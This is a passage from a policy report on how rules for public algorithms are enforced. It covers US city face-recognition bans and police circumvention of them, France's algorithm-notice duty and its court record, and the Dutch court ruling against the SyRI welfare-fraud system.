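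Human resources staff are best placed to report those employers because they can see how recruiters use the scores. The council's October hearing covered ten bills on AI. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, the US Chamber of Commerce's testimony against the package, Tomkowitz (2026) lists private rights of action and whistleblower bounties among the package's enforcement provisions. The Chamber objects that these overlapping methods would expose businesses to too much litigation. The bills described in its testimony are aimed at AI models, chatbots and advertising. A bounty in the hiring law would give recruiters a reason to tell the city when a score decides who gets an interview. Rejected applicants cannot report this because they don't see how the scores are used.

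## City bans on face recognition

From 2019 several US cities barred their own police and other agencies from using face recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. These cities decided that no procedure would make face recognition acceptable, unlike Canada, Illinois and New York City, which let organisations use automated systems if they follow certain procedures. The bans left officials less to interpret than those rules did, but police in San Francisco, Austin and New Orleans have still obtained face recognition results that their city's rules did not allow.

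### How a search leads to an arrest

An investigator starts with a "probe image", such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software compares the face with those in a database, which may hold millions of images, and returns the closest matches. An officer then decides which candidate, if any, is the suspect. MacMillan (2024), a Washington Post reporter, writes that the list can include dozens of people and that the result depends on image quality and the officer's biases.

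At least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, have said in lawsuits that police wrongly arrested them after face recognition searches. A federal study in 2019 found the tools less accurate on people of colour. Police usually treat a match as a lead, not evidence, so they rarely mention it in their reports. Prosecutors in most places do not have to tell the defendant about it.

Live face recognition compares everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted people and alerts officers to possible matches. If the cameras scanned 100,000 faces a day and the software wrongly matched one in 10,000, officers would receive ten false alerts a day, even if no wanted people walked past.

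### Why cities chose a ban

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, found that the danger face recognition poses to civil rights "substantially outweighs" its claimed benefits. According to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019), the ban's sponsor, Aaron Peskin, cited China's tracking of its Uighur population and an ACLU test in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with criminals.

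These examples support different objections. More accurate software would address the complaint about false matches, but it would make constant tracking easier. An impact assessment can require a more accurate product, but it does little for someone who objects to being identified in the street at all. Berkeley, California, already had an approval process under a 2018 law, which made the city show why a surveillance tool was in the public interest. A council proposal, City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019), sought to add a ban on face recognition.

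Daniel Castro of a technology policy foundation said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal that a ban would leave San Francisco "frozen in time with outdated technology", and that comparisons with China ignored US constitutional protections. San Francisco's police had stopped testing face recognition in 2017, and their representative objected instead to the rest of the ordinance, which they said would require two to four more employees.

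Police elsewhere argue that the technology catches people they would otherwise miss. New Orleans's police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told councillors in 2025 that her force had "seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert", according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. This is a serious argument when a camera has recorded a violent crime and no witness knows the attacker. A city could respond by allowing searches only for serious crimes, but it would then have to check each search, which a ban was meant to make unnecessary.

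### San Francisco's ordinance

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors first voted for the ban in May 2019. The board's *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) passed its final vote on 4 June by 10 to 1 and took effect on 15 July without the mayor's signature.

The ban covers any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person from their face. City departments may not obtain, keep or use the technology, or use information that comes from it. The ordinance lets departments use surveillance tools without approval in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. This exception does not seem to lift the ban, because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter.

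The ban does not bind private businesses, federal or state agencies, other cities' police, or federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt themselves by certifying that compliance would obstruct their investigations or prosecutions. A 2025 audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, lists face recognition software among the exempt technologies of both the district attorney and the sheriff.

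A department also does not break the law if it receives a face recognition result by accident, provided it did not ask for the result and logs it in its surveillance report.

For other surveillance tools, such as licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that forecasts crime, the 2019 ordinance set up an approval process:

1. The department writes an impact report on the tool's purpose, cost and effect on civil liberties.
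2. The city's Committee on Information Technology drafts a policy for using the tool and considers it at a public hearing.
3. The supervisors vote on the policy. Their stated standard is that the benefits must outweigh the costs and that the tool must not have a disparate impact on any community.
4. The department reports regularly on how it used the tool and whether it worked.

A San Francisco resident who believes a department has broken the law must notify the city in writing and give it 30 days to correct the violation. She can then ask a court to declare the conduct unlawful or order the city to stop. If she wins, the city pays her legal costs, but she receives no damages. A draft would have made knowing misuse a misdemeanour, but the city's Administrative Code does not contain that clause.

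The current code is weaker than the original in several ways.

| | 2019 ordinance | Current code |
|---|---|---|
| What the face recognition ban covers | Any face recognition technology | Face recognition on city-issued software and devices |
| Products with the function built in | No exception | Allowed on conditions, including that the department does not use the function |
| Who can sue | Any person | Any person affected |
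| Grounds for suing | Any violation, after 30 days' notice | A violation that the city has not corrected within 30 days |
| New police tools | Approval before use | A year's use before the police submit a policy, and continued use unless the supervisors reject it |
| Reports on approved tools | Every year | Every two years after the first |

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors made some of these changes within months. Its December 2019 amendment, *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology*, allowed products with built-in face recognition, since a department could hardly buy phones without it. It also ended the right to sue over a violation that the city had corrected in time. A department can correct a missing report by filing it, but a completed face search is harder to correct, and the code does not define what counts as correcting one.

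Because the rule covers only "city-issued" software, an officer might also argue that it does not apply to a search on another agency's computer. The police department has not taken that view, and in 2021 it told its officers that they could not obtain results from outside agencies either.

### Oakland, Somerville, Boston and Portland

In the summer of 2019, Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, banned their own agencies from using face recognition. Boston did the same in June 2020. The bans differ in how they treat results from outside sources. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 local bans and found that in six cities, including Boston, officials had said police could still receive such results. Boston's exception covered searches by other agencies. In Madison, Wisconsin, police said they could accept results from businesses.

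Some of these officials may have misread their own law. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, said that the department could use results from other agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow, an ACLU lawyer, replied that the ban had no exceptions and forbade spending any resources on face recognition, including an officer's time.

Portland, Oregon, went furthest, passing two ordinances in September 2020. The one for city bureaus took effect at once and gave them 90 days to assess their use of face recognition, according to ITPro's *Portland, Ore. passes a law banning facial-recognition technology*. The other, in force since 1 January 2021, bars businesses from using the technology in places open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities* starts from the principle that people in public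 spaces should be able to assume a reasonable degree of anonymity.

Amazon lobbied Portland for the first time, spending $12,000. The Portland Business Alliance asked for exceptions for airlines, banks, hotels and retailers, and the Oregon Bankers Association wanted banks to be able to give police evidence of robberies. The council kept an exception for uses that federal, state or local law requires, which covers border officers at the airport.

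Portland's ban gives people a much stronger remedy against businesses than San Francisco's gives them against the city. A person injured by a material violation can sue for $1,000 a day for each violation, plus legal fees (JD Supra's *Portland’s New Facial Recognition Ban Increases Litigation Risk, Creates Uncertainty*). A shop that unlawfully scanned a customer's face on ten days could owe that customer $10,000. Penalties under New York City's hiring law, by contrast, go to the city. The Portland customer would still have to find out that the shop had scanned her face.

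### Searches through agencies the ban does not bind

San Francisco's police have admitted to breaking the ban. *Addendum to the Inaugural SFPD Annual Surveillance Report* (Scott and Steeves, 2023), a memo from the police chief and his compliance manager to the city's technology committee, describes requests to a regional intelligence centre and to the police in neighbouring Daly City for five searches, all in investigations of violent crimes.

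| Date of request | Crime | Who received the request |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2020 | Robbery | Intelligence centre |
| 28 May 2020 | Robbery | Intelligence centre |
| 28 May 2020 | Assault on an elderly man | Intelligence centre |
| June 2021 | Stabbing | Intelligence centre |
| June 2021 | The same stabbing | Daly City police |

None of the searches produced a match. In the stabbing case, a San Francisco officer recognised the suspect from an ordinary police alert, 23 days after the attack.

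The department first trained its staff on the ordinance in September 2020, 14 months after it took effect, so officers may not have known about the ban when they made the 2020 requests. This is less likely for the June 2021 requests, because by then the department had also sent every officer a written bulletin on the ban. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests had violated the ordinance. The city imposed no consequences on the department, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined any officer.

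The five searches include only those that officers explicitly requested. In 2020 a similar centre, the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, identified a suspect in a San Francisco gun case after the police circulated his photo and asked for help. Its director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the centre runs a face search whenever it receives an identification request. The police said that several officers had already recognised the man.

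Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said that officers commonly sent out such photos knowing that others might run the search. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The public record does not settle the dispute, but it shows a weakness in the exception for accidental receipt, because an officer who knows how the centre works can get a search without requesting it.

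In 2020, the city council of Austin, Texas, passed a resolution that barred city employees from using face recognition or information obtained from it, unless the city manager approved a search in an emergency. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed police in the suburb of Leander at least six times to ask for searches, and Leander sent results in at least seven other cases. Some searches appeared to produce matches, and prosecutors charged at least two of the men identified. One said he was innocent. The Austin police department said it had never authorised the searches and would investigate.

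Pittsburgh councillor Ricky Burgess had predicted this when his city passed a ban that year. He told colleagues that the city already used face recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and called the bill "window dressing".

### Lawsuits and looser rules in San Francisco

In 2020 three protesters sued San Francisco over police access to private cameras, testing the ordinance's rules on surveillance other than face recognition (ACLU of Northern California, *Williams v. City and County of San Francisco (Illegal Surveillance)*). They were able to sue because EFF had obtained records showing that police had a live link to more than 400 cameras during the George Floyd protests.

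In June 2023 Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, notified the city that the police had missed the ordinance's 180-day deadline for submitting policies on the tools they already had. The San Francisco Police Department replied in *San Francisco Administrative Code 19B.8 (a)- Allegation of 19B Violation* (2023) that 32 departments had needed more than 180 impact reports and as many policies, while the technology committee had three full-time staff. Secure Justice sued in July 2024. According to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), the group alleged 42 failures to give the required notice and accused the police of outsourcing face searches. Neither 48 Hills nor the controller's audit, both from October 2025, reports a ruling.

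In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened the law by approving Proposition E, which exempted police drones and public cameras from the approval process and gave the police a year to try new tools. The controller's auditors note that the drones police use in vehicle pursuits may include face recognition, so the vote also created an exception to the ban.

In September 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues proposed to stop courts from awarding legal fees to people who win lawsuits under the ordinance (The Voice of San Francisco). Dorsey said the fees encouraged baseless and costly suits. EFF objected that the right to sue and recover fees was an important safeguard that had survived earlier changes. Since the ordinance offers no damages, few residents could afford to sue without fee awards. The published code still contains the fee provision.

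### New Orleans from ban to live alerts

New Orleans's council banned face recognition in December 2020, a month after the local news site The Lens reported that police had been using the software despite years of denials (*New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, The Lens, 2020).

The ban lasted 19 months. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request searches when investigating violent offences (Police Magazine (2022)). A follow-up ordinance in August allowed police to search for a suspect only after a crime and as a last resort, and barred them from using the technology for surveillance. Its drafters had wanted a judge to approve each request, but the council dropped the requirement after the city's criminal court judges said they needed to understand the technology better first, according to The Lens' *Council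 passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

By 2023, Project NOLA, a private nonprofit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, had put face recognition cameras on bars, hotels and balconies in the French Quarter of New Orleans. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, counts more than 200 of them. The system compared passers-by with a list of wanted people that Lagarde maintained, and an app sent possible matches to officers' phones. These alerts played a part in dozens of arrests, and police did not tell the people they arrested about them.

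The Washington Post made the arrangement public in May 2025. Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts in April, amid questions about their legality, and then asked the council to loosen the rules (Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025)). Lagarde says he was always open about the technology. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that local law allowed some face recognition, but not live face recognition by an outside organisation.

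The city's district attorney, Jason Williams, compared a tip from Lagarde to one from a neighbour who sees a crime from her window. The comparison works for Lagarde's ordinary cameras, but not for those that check everyone on the street against a list of suspects. The 2022 rules were aimed at that kind of automated surveillance.

A proposed New Orleans ordinance would have legalised live alerts for missing persons and for 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. French (2025) reports in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* that councillor Eugene Green, who co-wrote the ordinance, credited the cameras with finding two suspects. Critics feared that immigration officers would demand the data, because a new state law made it a crime for local officials to refuse such requests. The council delayed its vote and did not pass the ordinance.

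Police appear to have kept using face recognition after the pause. Emails obtained by the researcher Matthew Wollenweber show officers still sending Lagarde photos of suspects in November 2025, seven months later. Stanley (2026) reports in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, an ACLU analysis from April, that Wollenweber found no order telling officers to stop. The department dismissed his complaint against the officers on the ground that sending the photos was not a "use" of face recognition. The emails are strong evidence for late 2025, but Stanley's conclusion that the practice continued into 2026 is an inference, because the department had released no later records.

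### Is a ban easier to enforce?

San Francisco's ordinance combines a ban with procedural duties. An email asking for a face search is enough to prove a breach of the ban once it comes to light, and the police did not dispute theirs. The procedural duties have been harder to enforce, even where the failure is obvious. In October 2025 the controller's auditors found that 31 tools predating the ordinance, 22 of them belonging to the police, still had no approved policy. Departments may lawfully keep using those tools until the supervisors decide, so they lose nothing by delaying.

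Breaches of a ban can be hard to detect even when the rule is clear. Journalists, campaigners and a police department's own report uncovered the searches in San Francisco, Austin and New Orleans. In San Francisco, the same auditors found that no city body was responsible for monitoring compliance. The police there report on themselves, like the agencies in New York City's inventory of algorithms. Procedural duties are therefore still useful alongside a ban, since a reporting requirement produced San Francisco's only official list of breaches.

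People who are arrested have the strongest reason to look for a breach of the ban. They have a court case and usually a lawyer, but they may never learn that software identified them. A city could require its officers to record in each case file who identified the suspect and how, including any search by an outside agency, and to give that record to the defence. Idaho gives defendants a similar right to see the data behind their pretrial risk scores.

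## France and the Netherlands: enforcement through the courts

In France and the Netherlands, judges can cancel an automated decision or strike down the law behind an automated system. French agencies must tell people when an algorithm helped to decide their case, and since 1 July 2020 a fully automated decision without that notice is void. A study of 163 French rulings found only one decision annulled because the notice was missing. In February 2020 a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life.

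### What French agencies must disclose

The Digital Republic Act of 7 October 2016 created three duties for public bodies that base decisions about individuals, companies or associations on an algorithm.

| Duty | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Any public body | A statement that an algorithm contributed to the decision |
| Explanation | Any public body, if the person asks | The rules of the algorithm and how the body applied them to her |
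| Publication | Larger bodies only | The rules of the main algorithms, online |

According to data.gouv.fr's official guide *Les algorithmes publics*, the publication duty applies to administrations with more than 50 full-time staff and local authorities with more than 3,500 residents.

The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) sets out what the notice must contain. It must give the purpose of the algorithm and remind the person that she can ask for its rules. If she asks, the agency must give her four things, which Etalab (2020), the government's open data unit, listed in a presentation for officials:

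- how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way
- the data it processed and where the data came from
- its parameters and their weighting, applied to her situation
- the operations it carried out

If an agency has cut a woman's housing benefit because of a wrong income figure, a full answer would let her find and correct the error. Canadian officials recommended borrowing this list for their own directive.

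The duties have an exception for information whose disclosure would harm interests such as national security or the detection of offences. An agency could therefore try to withhold the notice for an algorithm that looks for fraud.

### The nullity rule and its gap

The government did not want a compulsory notice. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Senate added it in 2016 because people could not request an explanation if they did not know an algorithm had been used. Two years later, senators saw that agencies were reluctant to comply and proposed voiding any algorithmic decision that lacked the notice.

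The government accepted the sanction but narrowed it. Its amendment, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018), attached the sanction to the article of France's data protection act on decisions that software makes alone. The government acknowledged in the explanatory note that the notice duty covers more than those decisions. An income tax bill that software calculates without human involvement is therefore void if it lacks the notice. If an official makes the final decision with an algorithm's help, the notice is still compulsory, but the law does not state what happens if it is missing.

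Ducros and colleagues argue that judges could already annul such decisions under the 2016 act, and that the 2018 change made this less clear because it seemed to attach consequences only to full automation. French courts annul a decision for a formal fault only if the fault is substantial, such as a failure to give reasons. They argue that a missing notice should count as a substantial fault because it keeps the person from learning the reasons in the algorithm.

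### Two rulings by the Constitutional Council

A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews whether statutes are constitutional, to strike down the rules on fully automated decisions. The Council's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld them with limits. An agency must be able to explain to a person, in detail and in understandable terms, how the algorithm handled their case. It therefore may not let an algorithm decide alone if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the agency checking and approving the changes. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it has to keep secret.

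These limits still allow an agency to use a machine-learning model that engineers train on past cases and then leave unchanged, as long as the agency can explain the results. They apply only to decisions made without human involvement, so they do not directly cover software that recommends a decision to an official.

The second case concerned university admissions. Applicants use a national platform, Parcoursup, and some universities then rank them with their own software. A 2018 law largely exempted universities from the disclosure duties to protect the secrecy of admissions panels. Only rejected applicants could ask for the criteria, and only for their own cases. The student union UNEF wanted to see the criteria, and a court in Guadeloupe ordered one university to release them. In June 2019 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned that order.

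UNEF then challenged the exemption itself, and the Conseil d'État referred the question to the Constitutional Council in January 2020. According to the Council's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), it kept the exemption on condition that every university publish its criteria after each admissions round and state how far it used an algorithm to apply them. Universities do not have to publish the algorithm. The information comes too late for that year's applicants, but the next year's can use it.

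### One annulment in 163 rulings

Ducros and colleagues found 163 administrative court rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 that cited the notice duty, about six a month. All but two concerned welfare benefits. In most, a benefits office had ordered someone to repay money it believed it had overpaid.

One lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimant in 90% of the cases. He had trained in internet law before he took up welfare cases, and he brought the argument from that field. The concentration of cases in welfare is therefore weak evidence of where agencies use algorithms most. If Desfarges had specialised in tax or housing, the French courts might have had almost no welfare cases about the notice.

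The courts nearly always rejected the argument, usually for the same reason. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, uses a risk score to help choose which recipients to check. An inspector then examines the recipient's file and identifies any overpayment. Judges reasoned that the algorithm had only selected the file and that the repayment order was the inspector's decision, so the order did not need a notice.

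The courts also gave other reasons that made it even harder for claimants. In five rulings, the court faulted the claimant for not proving that the agency had used an algorithm, although she did not know because the agency had not given her the required notice. In eight, the court suggested that the duty covers only decisions based solely on an algorithm, which contradicts the wording of the 2016 act. In thirty-seven, the court remarked that the law requires agencies to provide the information only on request.

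The one success came in the administrative court in Cergy-Pontoise, near Paris, on 6 December 2022. A woman contested an order to repay housing benefit, saying that an algorithm had produced it, and the benefits office did not deny this. The court held that an inspector's investigation did not rule out the use of an algorithm, and annulled the order for a defect of form. The next day the same court rejected the same argument against the same office, finding that the decision had followed an inspector's report. The first challenge seems to have succeeded because the office did not deny using an algorithm.

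The court based this ruling on the general notice duty, not the 2020 nullity rule. The lack of annulments under the nullity rule could mean that agencies do put the notice on fully automated decisions, or that people do not check for it. The study's sample cannot show which is true, since almost all of its cases involved an inspector.

About 65 claimants in the study's list of cases won at least partly on other grounds. Very few of those who lost appealed. They can appeal only to the Conseil d'État, where legal aid is hard to get, so that court has had few chances to settle what the notice duty means.

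Asking agencies directly did not work much better. In 2023 the researchers sent requests about 14 algorithms, ranging from a metro turnstile to a model that estimates the risk of tax fraud. They received six substantive answers, and five were refusals. The sixth came from the public employment service, Pôle emploi, which released the source code of a tool that ranks jobseekers' emails by priority. Fourteen requests are too few to give a reliable rate, but they covered both public and private bodies and several legal grounds.

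### Does it matter who gets checked?

The courts' distinction between choosing a file and deciding the case has some logic. If a woman was overpaid €1,000, she owes it whether an algorithm, a tip or random selection led the inspector to her. Annulling the order over a missing notice would also help her only temporarily, because the agency can usually issue a corrected one.

Still, choosing which files to inspect can treat groups unequally even when every repayment order is correct. Suppose 1,000 single parents and 1,000 other recipients receive benefits, and 10% of each group have been overpaid. Inspectors use the score to select 300 of the single parents and 100 of the others.

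| | Recipients | Overpaid | Checked | Ordered to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 30 |
| Others | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

If the score is no better than chance at finding overpayments within each group, single parents are three times as likely to have to repay, even though they were overpaid no more often. A judge reviewing one of the 30 orders would find nothing wrong with it, because the inequality shows only in figures for the whole system.

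### The challenge to the family benefits score

In October 2024, a coalition of 15 organisations therefore challenged the CNAF score as a whole, asking the Conseil d'État to review it under data protection and discrimination law. Ten more joined in January 2026. The Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement from one of the organisations, reports that the algorithm analyses the personal data of more than 32 million people every month.

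Paula Forteza, a member of parliament, had already asked the government in the Assemblée nationale's *Transparence des algorithmes publics* whether CNAF applied the notice.

The lawsuit has already revealed more information than the individual cases did. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the fund published the source code of its current algorithm on 15 January 2026, after previously refusing to do so. The coalition also obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 and gave it to the court. La Quadrature du Net says the study recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects, but the group is a party to the case, so its description is not neutral.

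In November 2025 a working group of CNAF's ethics committee warned of a real risk that a court would treat the score as an automated decision, even with a person involved, if it found the score decisive (CNAF (2025)). The EU's highest court had reasoned similarly in the SCHUFA case, and France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, has suggested extending that reasoning to French benefit checks. But the SCHUFA ruling keeps the score separate from the decision that follows, so Ducros and colleagues suggest that claimants might do better to challenge their selection for a check than the repayment order.

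The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU court, whose answer would apply across the Union. It expected a hearing in the spring of 2026, but no ruling is publicly known.

### How SyRI flagged people

SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked records from different Dutch government bodies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. A law in force since January 2014 authorised it. DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that four local authorities used it.

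A project worked in stages:

1. A group of bodies, such as a municipality, the tax office and the benefits agency, asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI, often on a particular neighbourhood.
2. A separate organisation collected their files, replaced names with codes and linked the records.
3. Software compared the linked records with a risk model, a set of indicators that together suggested fraud.
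4. The organisation restored the identities of people who matched the model, and analysts at the ministry examined those cases.
5. The minister sent a risk report on each remaining person to the bodies taking part, which could then investigate.

The decree listed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, education, debts and health insurance. The system could, for example, flag someone who claimed benefits as a single person at an address where other records suggested two people lived. The government did not tell people when it produced a risk report on them, so someone under investigation might never learn that software had prompted the investigation. Reports stayed in a register for up to two years.

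In 2018 a coalition of civil rights and privacy organisations sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, wrote to the court in support, concerned that the government was aiming the system at poor neighbourhoods.

### Why the Hague court struck the law down

The ruling of 5 February 2020 relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with that right if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate, and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. The Hague District Court decided the case on necessity, which requires a fair balance between the benefit to society and the intrusion into people's lives (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

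The judges agreed with the state that fraud undermines support for social security and that the government may use new technology, including linked data, to fight it. But they said a government that uses new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance, and they found the safeguards in the SyRI law inadequate.

The main problem was a lack of transparency. The state would not disclose the risk models or indicators, arguing that fraudsters could adjust their behaviour. It described SyRI as a simple comparison of records, while the claimants suspected data mining and self-learning software. The court could not determine from the law or the evidence who was right. Nor could it assess whether the state had dealt with the danger of discrimination, a serious concern because SyRI was used on so-called problem neighbourhoods.

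The court also found that the law allowed the state to process almost any kind of personal data and did not require an independent body to review beforehand whether a project needed all of it. It therefore declared that the section of the act on SyRI and the related chapter of the decree had no binding force.

The state lost partly because it kept the system secret. A government that published its indicators, limited the data and had an outside body review each project could argue that it had met the court's objections.

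The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, or decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It considered it enough that a report significantly affected a person's private life. It also did not rule on whether the law was precise enough. It refused to order the state to publish the risk models, so people flagged by SyRI did not learn from the ruling how the software had chosen them.

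### After the ruling

The government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal, so no higher Dutch court reviewed the court's reasoning. Parliament later passed a wider law on data sharing between public bodies, which critics called "Super SyRI". The Senate approved it in 2024. Dutch agencies kept using other software to decide whom to check.

A scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, increased the pressure for openness. In early 2021 parliament asked for a public register of government algorithms. The register opened in December 2022, and a supervisor for algorithms started work within the data protection authority in 2023, as a minister told the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house.

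The Dutch government's Algorithm Register has grown quickly. It held 994 entries in early February 2025. Waag's *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, an undated guide for people who help others with digital services, reports more than 1,300.

Dutch public bodies have no general legal duty to register their algorithms. The register was not binding and many algorithms were missing, according to a motion in the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house. In a November 2025 letter to that house, available on the website of the Eerste Kamer, the Senate, the responsible ministry wrote that it "encourages" public bodies to publish. The Open State Foundation (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, reported that ministries had promised in December 2023 that the register would be complete in 2025. It also noted that a planned bill on algorithm transparency had not appeared.

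The deadlines have since moved. The government said in a letter of 10 July 2026 (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering*) that national bodies would register their risk-selection algorithms by the end of that year. They may leave out details, such as selection criteria, that fraudsters could exploit. The state made the same argument for withholding details of SyRI, although even a partial entry reveals that a system exists.

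The tax office's entries show how incomplete the register can be. In 2025 the finance ministry told the Tweede Kamer that the office had 84 "impactful" algorithms, the category below high-risk AI. The office had dealt with 39 of them and, after combining some, published 35 entries. The figure of 84 is more useful than the total for the whole register because it shows how many systems should be listed. Canada's federal register and New York City's inventory have no such figure.

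Some entries also contain little information. Of the ten most recently updated in early February 2025, seven had an empty field for the impact assessment. Several of these covered harmless tasks such as road inspection, but two were impactful algorithms for checking payroll taxes and employee data.

One of the systems missing from the register belongs to the benefits office. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), published on 5 December and based on reporting by de Volkskrant, describes an algorithm that the office has used since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay large sums in childcare benefit. The office offers them a personal adviser, and more than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. In May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that colleagues who look for abuse could also see the advisers' notes. The office has until the end of 2026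 to register its algorithms, so it has not missed its deadline, but for now parents cannot look up how the system that selected them works.

### One claimant or a coalition

An individual lawsuit and a challenge by organisations require different knowledge and can achieve different things.

| | Individuals contesting French repayment orders | Coalition against the CNAF score | Coalition against SyRI |
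|---|---|---|---|
| What claimants must know | That software helped to decide their own case | That the score exists and roughly how it works | What the published law allowed |
| What the court examines | One decision | The scoring system | The law behind the system |
| Result | One annulment for a missing notice in 163 rulings | No ruling publicly known after two years | Law struck down within two years |
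| Who benefits | The claimant | Everyone scored, if the challenge succeeds | Everyone the system could have covered |

The SyRI coalition could challenge the system without seeing its risk model because the government had put it into a specific law, an advantage few others will have. The government's secrecy about the model then counted against it. The CNAF coalition had no such law to challenge and had to collect evidence about the algorithm. A government that wants to avoid a ruling like the Dutch one could therefore have a reason not to write a dedicated law, unless other rules force it to disclose its systems.

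Organisations also need money, lawyers and years to bring a case. SyRI was in use for six years before the court ended it, and the ruling did not compensate people the system had wrongly flagged. The French route offers no damages for a missing notice either, whereas Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people claim a fixed sum.

Better individual notices would help both kinds of case, because people who learn that software selected them can sue or take their evidence to an organisation. A Dutch parliamentary motion calls on the government to tell people whenever partly or fully automated risk selection has led to a decision about them, and to explain how they can object. Such notices would avoid the gap in France, where judges have treated the selection stage as separate from the decision. In July 2026 the government replied that it would first wait for a study of algorithms and administrative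 law, expected by the end of the year. Until then, it plans to mention risk selection only in general privacy statements and the register.

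## What the rules have in common and where they differ

Eight of the rules have enough of a record to compare. The Dutch case differs from the others because the SyRI law authorised a system, and general human rights law provided the check on it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who first decides whether it applies | What they must publish | Who checks | Sanction | Record to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
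| Canada: impact assessments | Federal departments | The department | Assessment and peer review | The department, with Treasury Board Secretariat oversight | Internal measures, no fine | About 25 assessments, no known sanction |
| New York City: yearly reports on its own tools | City agencies | The agency | List of tools | City technology office | None | 86 tools for 2025, list incomplete |
| Illinois: AI-scored video interviews | Employers | The employer | Nothing | Nobody for notice and consent; a state department receives race data | None | No race data in three years |
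| New York City: hiring audits | Employers and employment agencies | The employer | Audit summary | City consumer department, mainly after complaints | Up to $1,500 per violation | 18 audits among 391 employers, no publicly known penalty |
| San Francisco: face recognition ban | City departments | The ordinance leaves little to decide | Reports on surveillance tools | Residents, in court | Court order, no damages | Five searches in breach, no consequences |
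| California: pretrial risk tools | Pretrial agencies | The law names the use | Questions, weights and validation results | Judicial Council collects data | None | Reports published |
| France: algorithm notices | Public bodies | The agency | Rules of the main algorithms, for larger bodies | Administrative courts | Annulment of the decision | One annulment in 163 rulings |
| Netherlands: SyRI | National government | The law names the system | Nothing about the risk models | A court, after organisations sued | Law loses its force | Struck down in 2020 |

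### Organisations decide whether a rule applies to them

In five of the eight cases, the organisation that uses the software first decides whether the rule covers it. Some Canadian departments concluded that software with a minor role in a decision was exempt. New York's education department left lesson-planning software off its report. Most employers that answered researchers' questions about the city's hiring law said it did not apply to them, and outsiders can't check that. French courts can review the agency's view but have usually agreed with it.

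San Francisco's ban, California's pretrial law and the SyRI law avoid this problem by naming a technology, a use or a system. An auditor can establish that police ran a face search without asking how the officer interpreted the result. But these rules are narrow. San Francisco's ban does not cover other police software, and officers got around it by asking agencies outside the ban to run face searches for them.

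### Affected people do not know that software was involved

The Dutch government did not tell people when SyRI produced a report on them, and a person arrested after a face search may never learn that the search took place. Canada, France, Illinois and New York City all require some form of notice, but people receive it only if the organisation has accepted that the rule applies.

Illinois comes closest to an exception. Applicants there must consent before the interview, so they at least know that software may score them. Those who sued HireVue had been interviewed on camera and could seek damages under a separate privacy law. Defendants in Idaho are also better placed than most, since they usually have a lawyer and can see the data behind their pretrial score.

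### Publication rarely leads to anything

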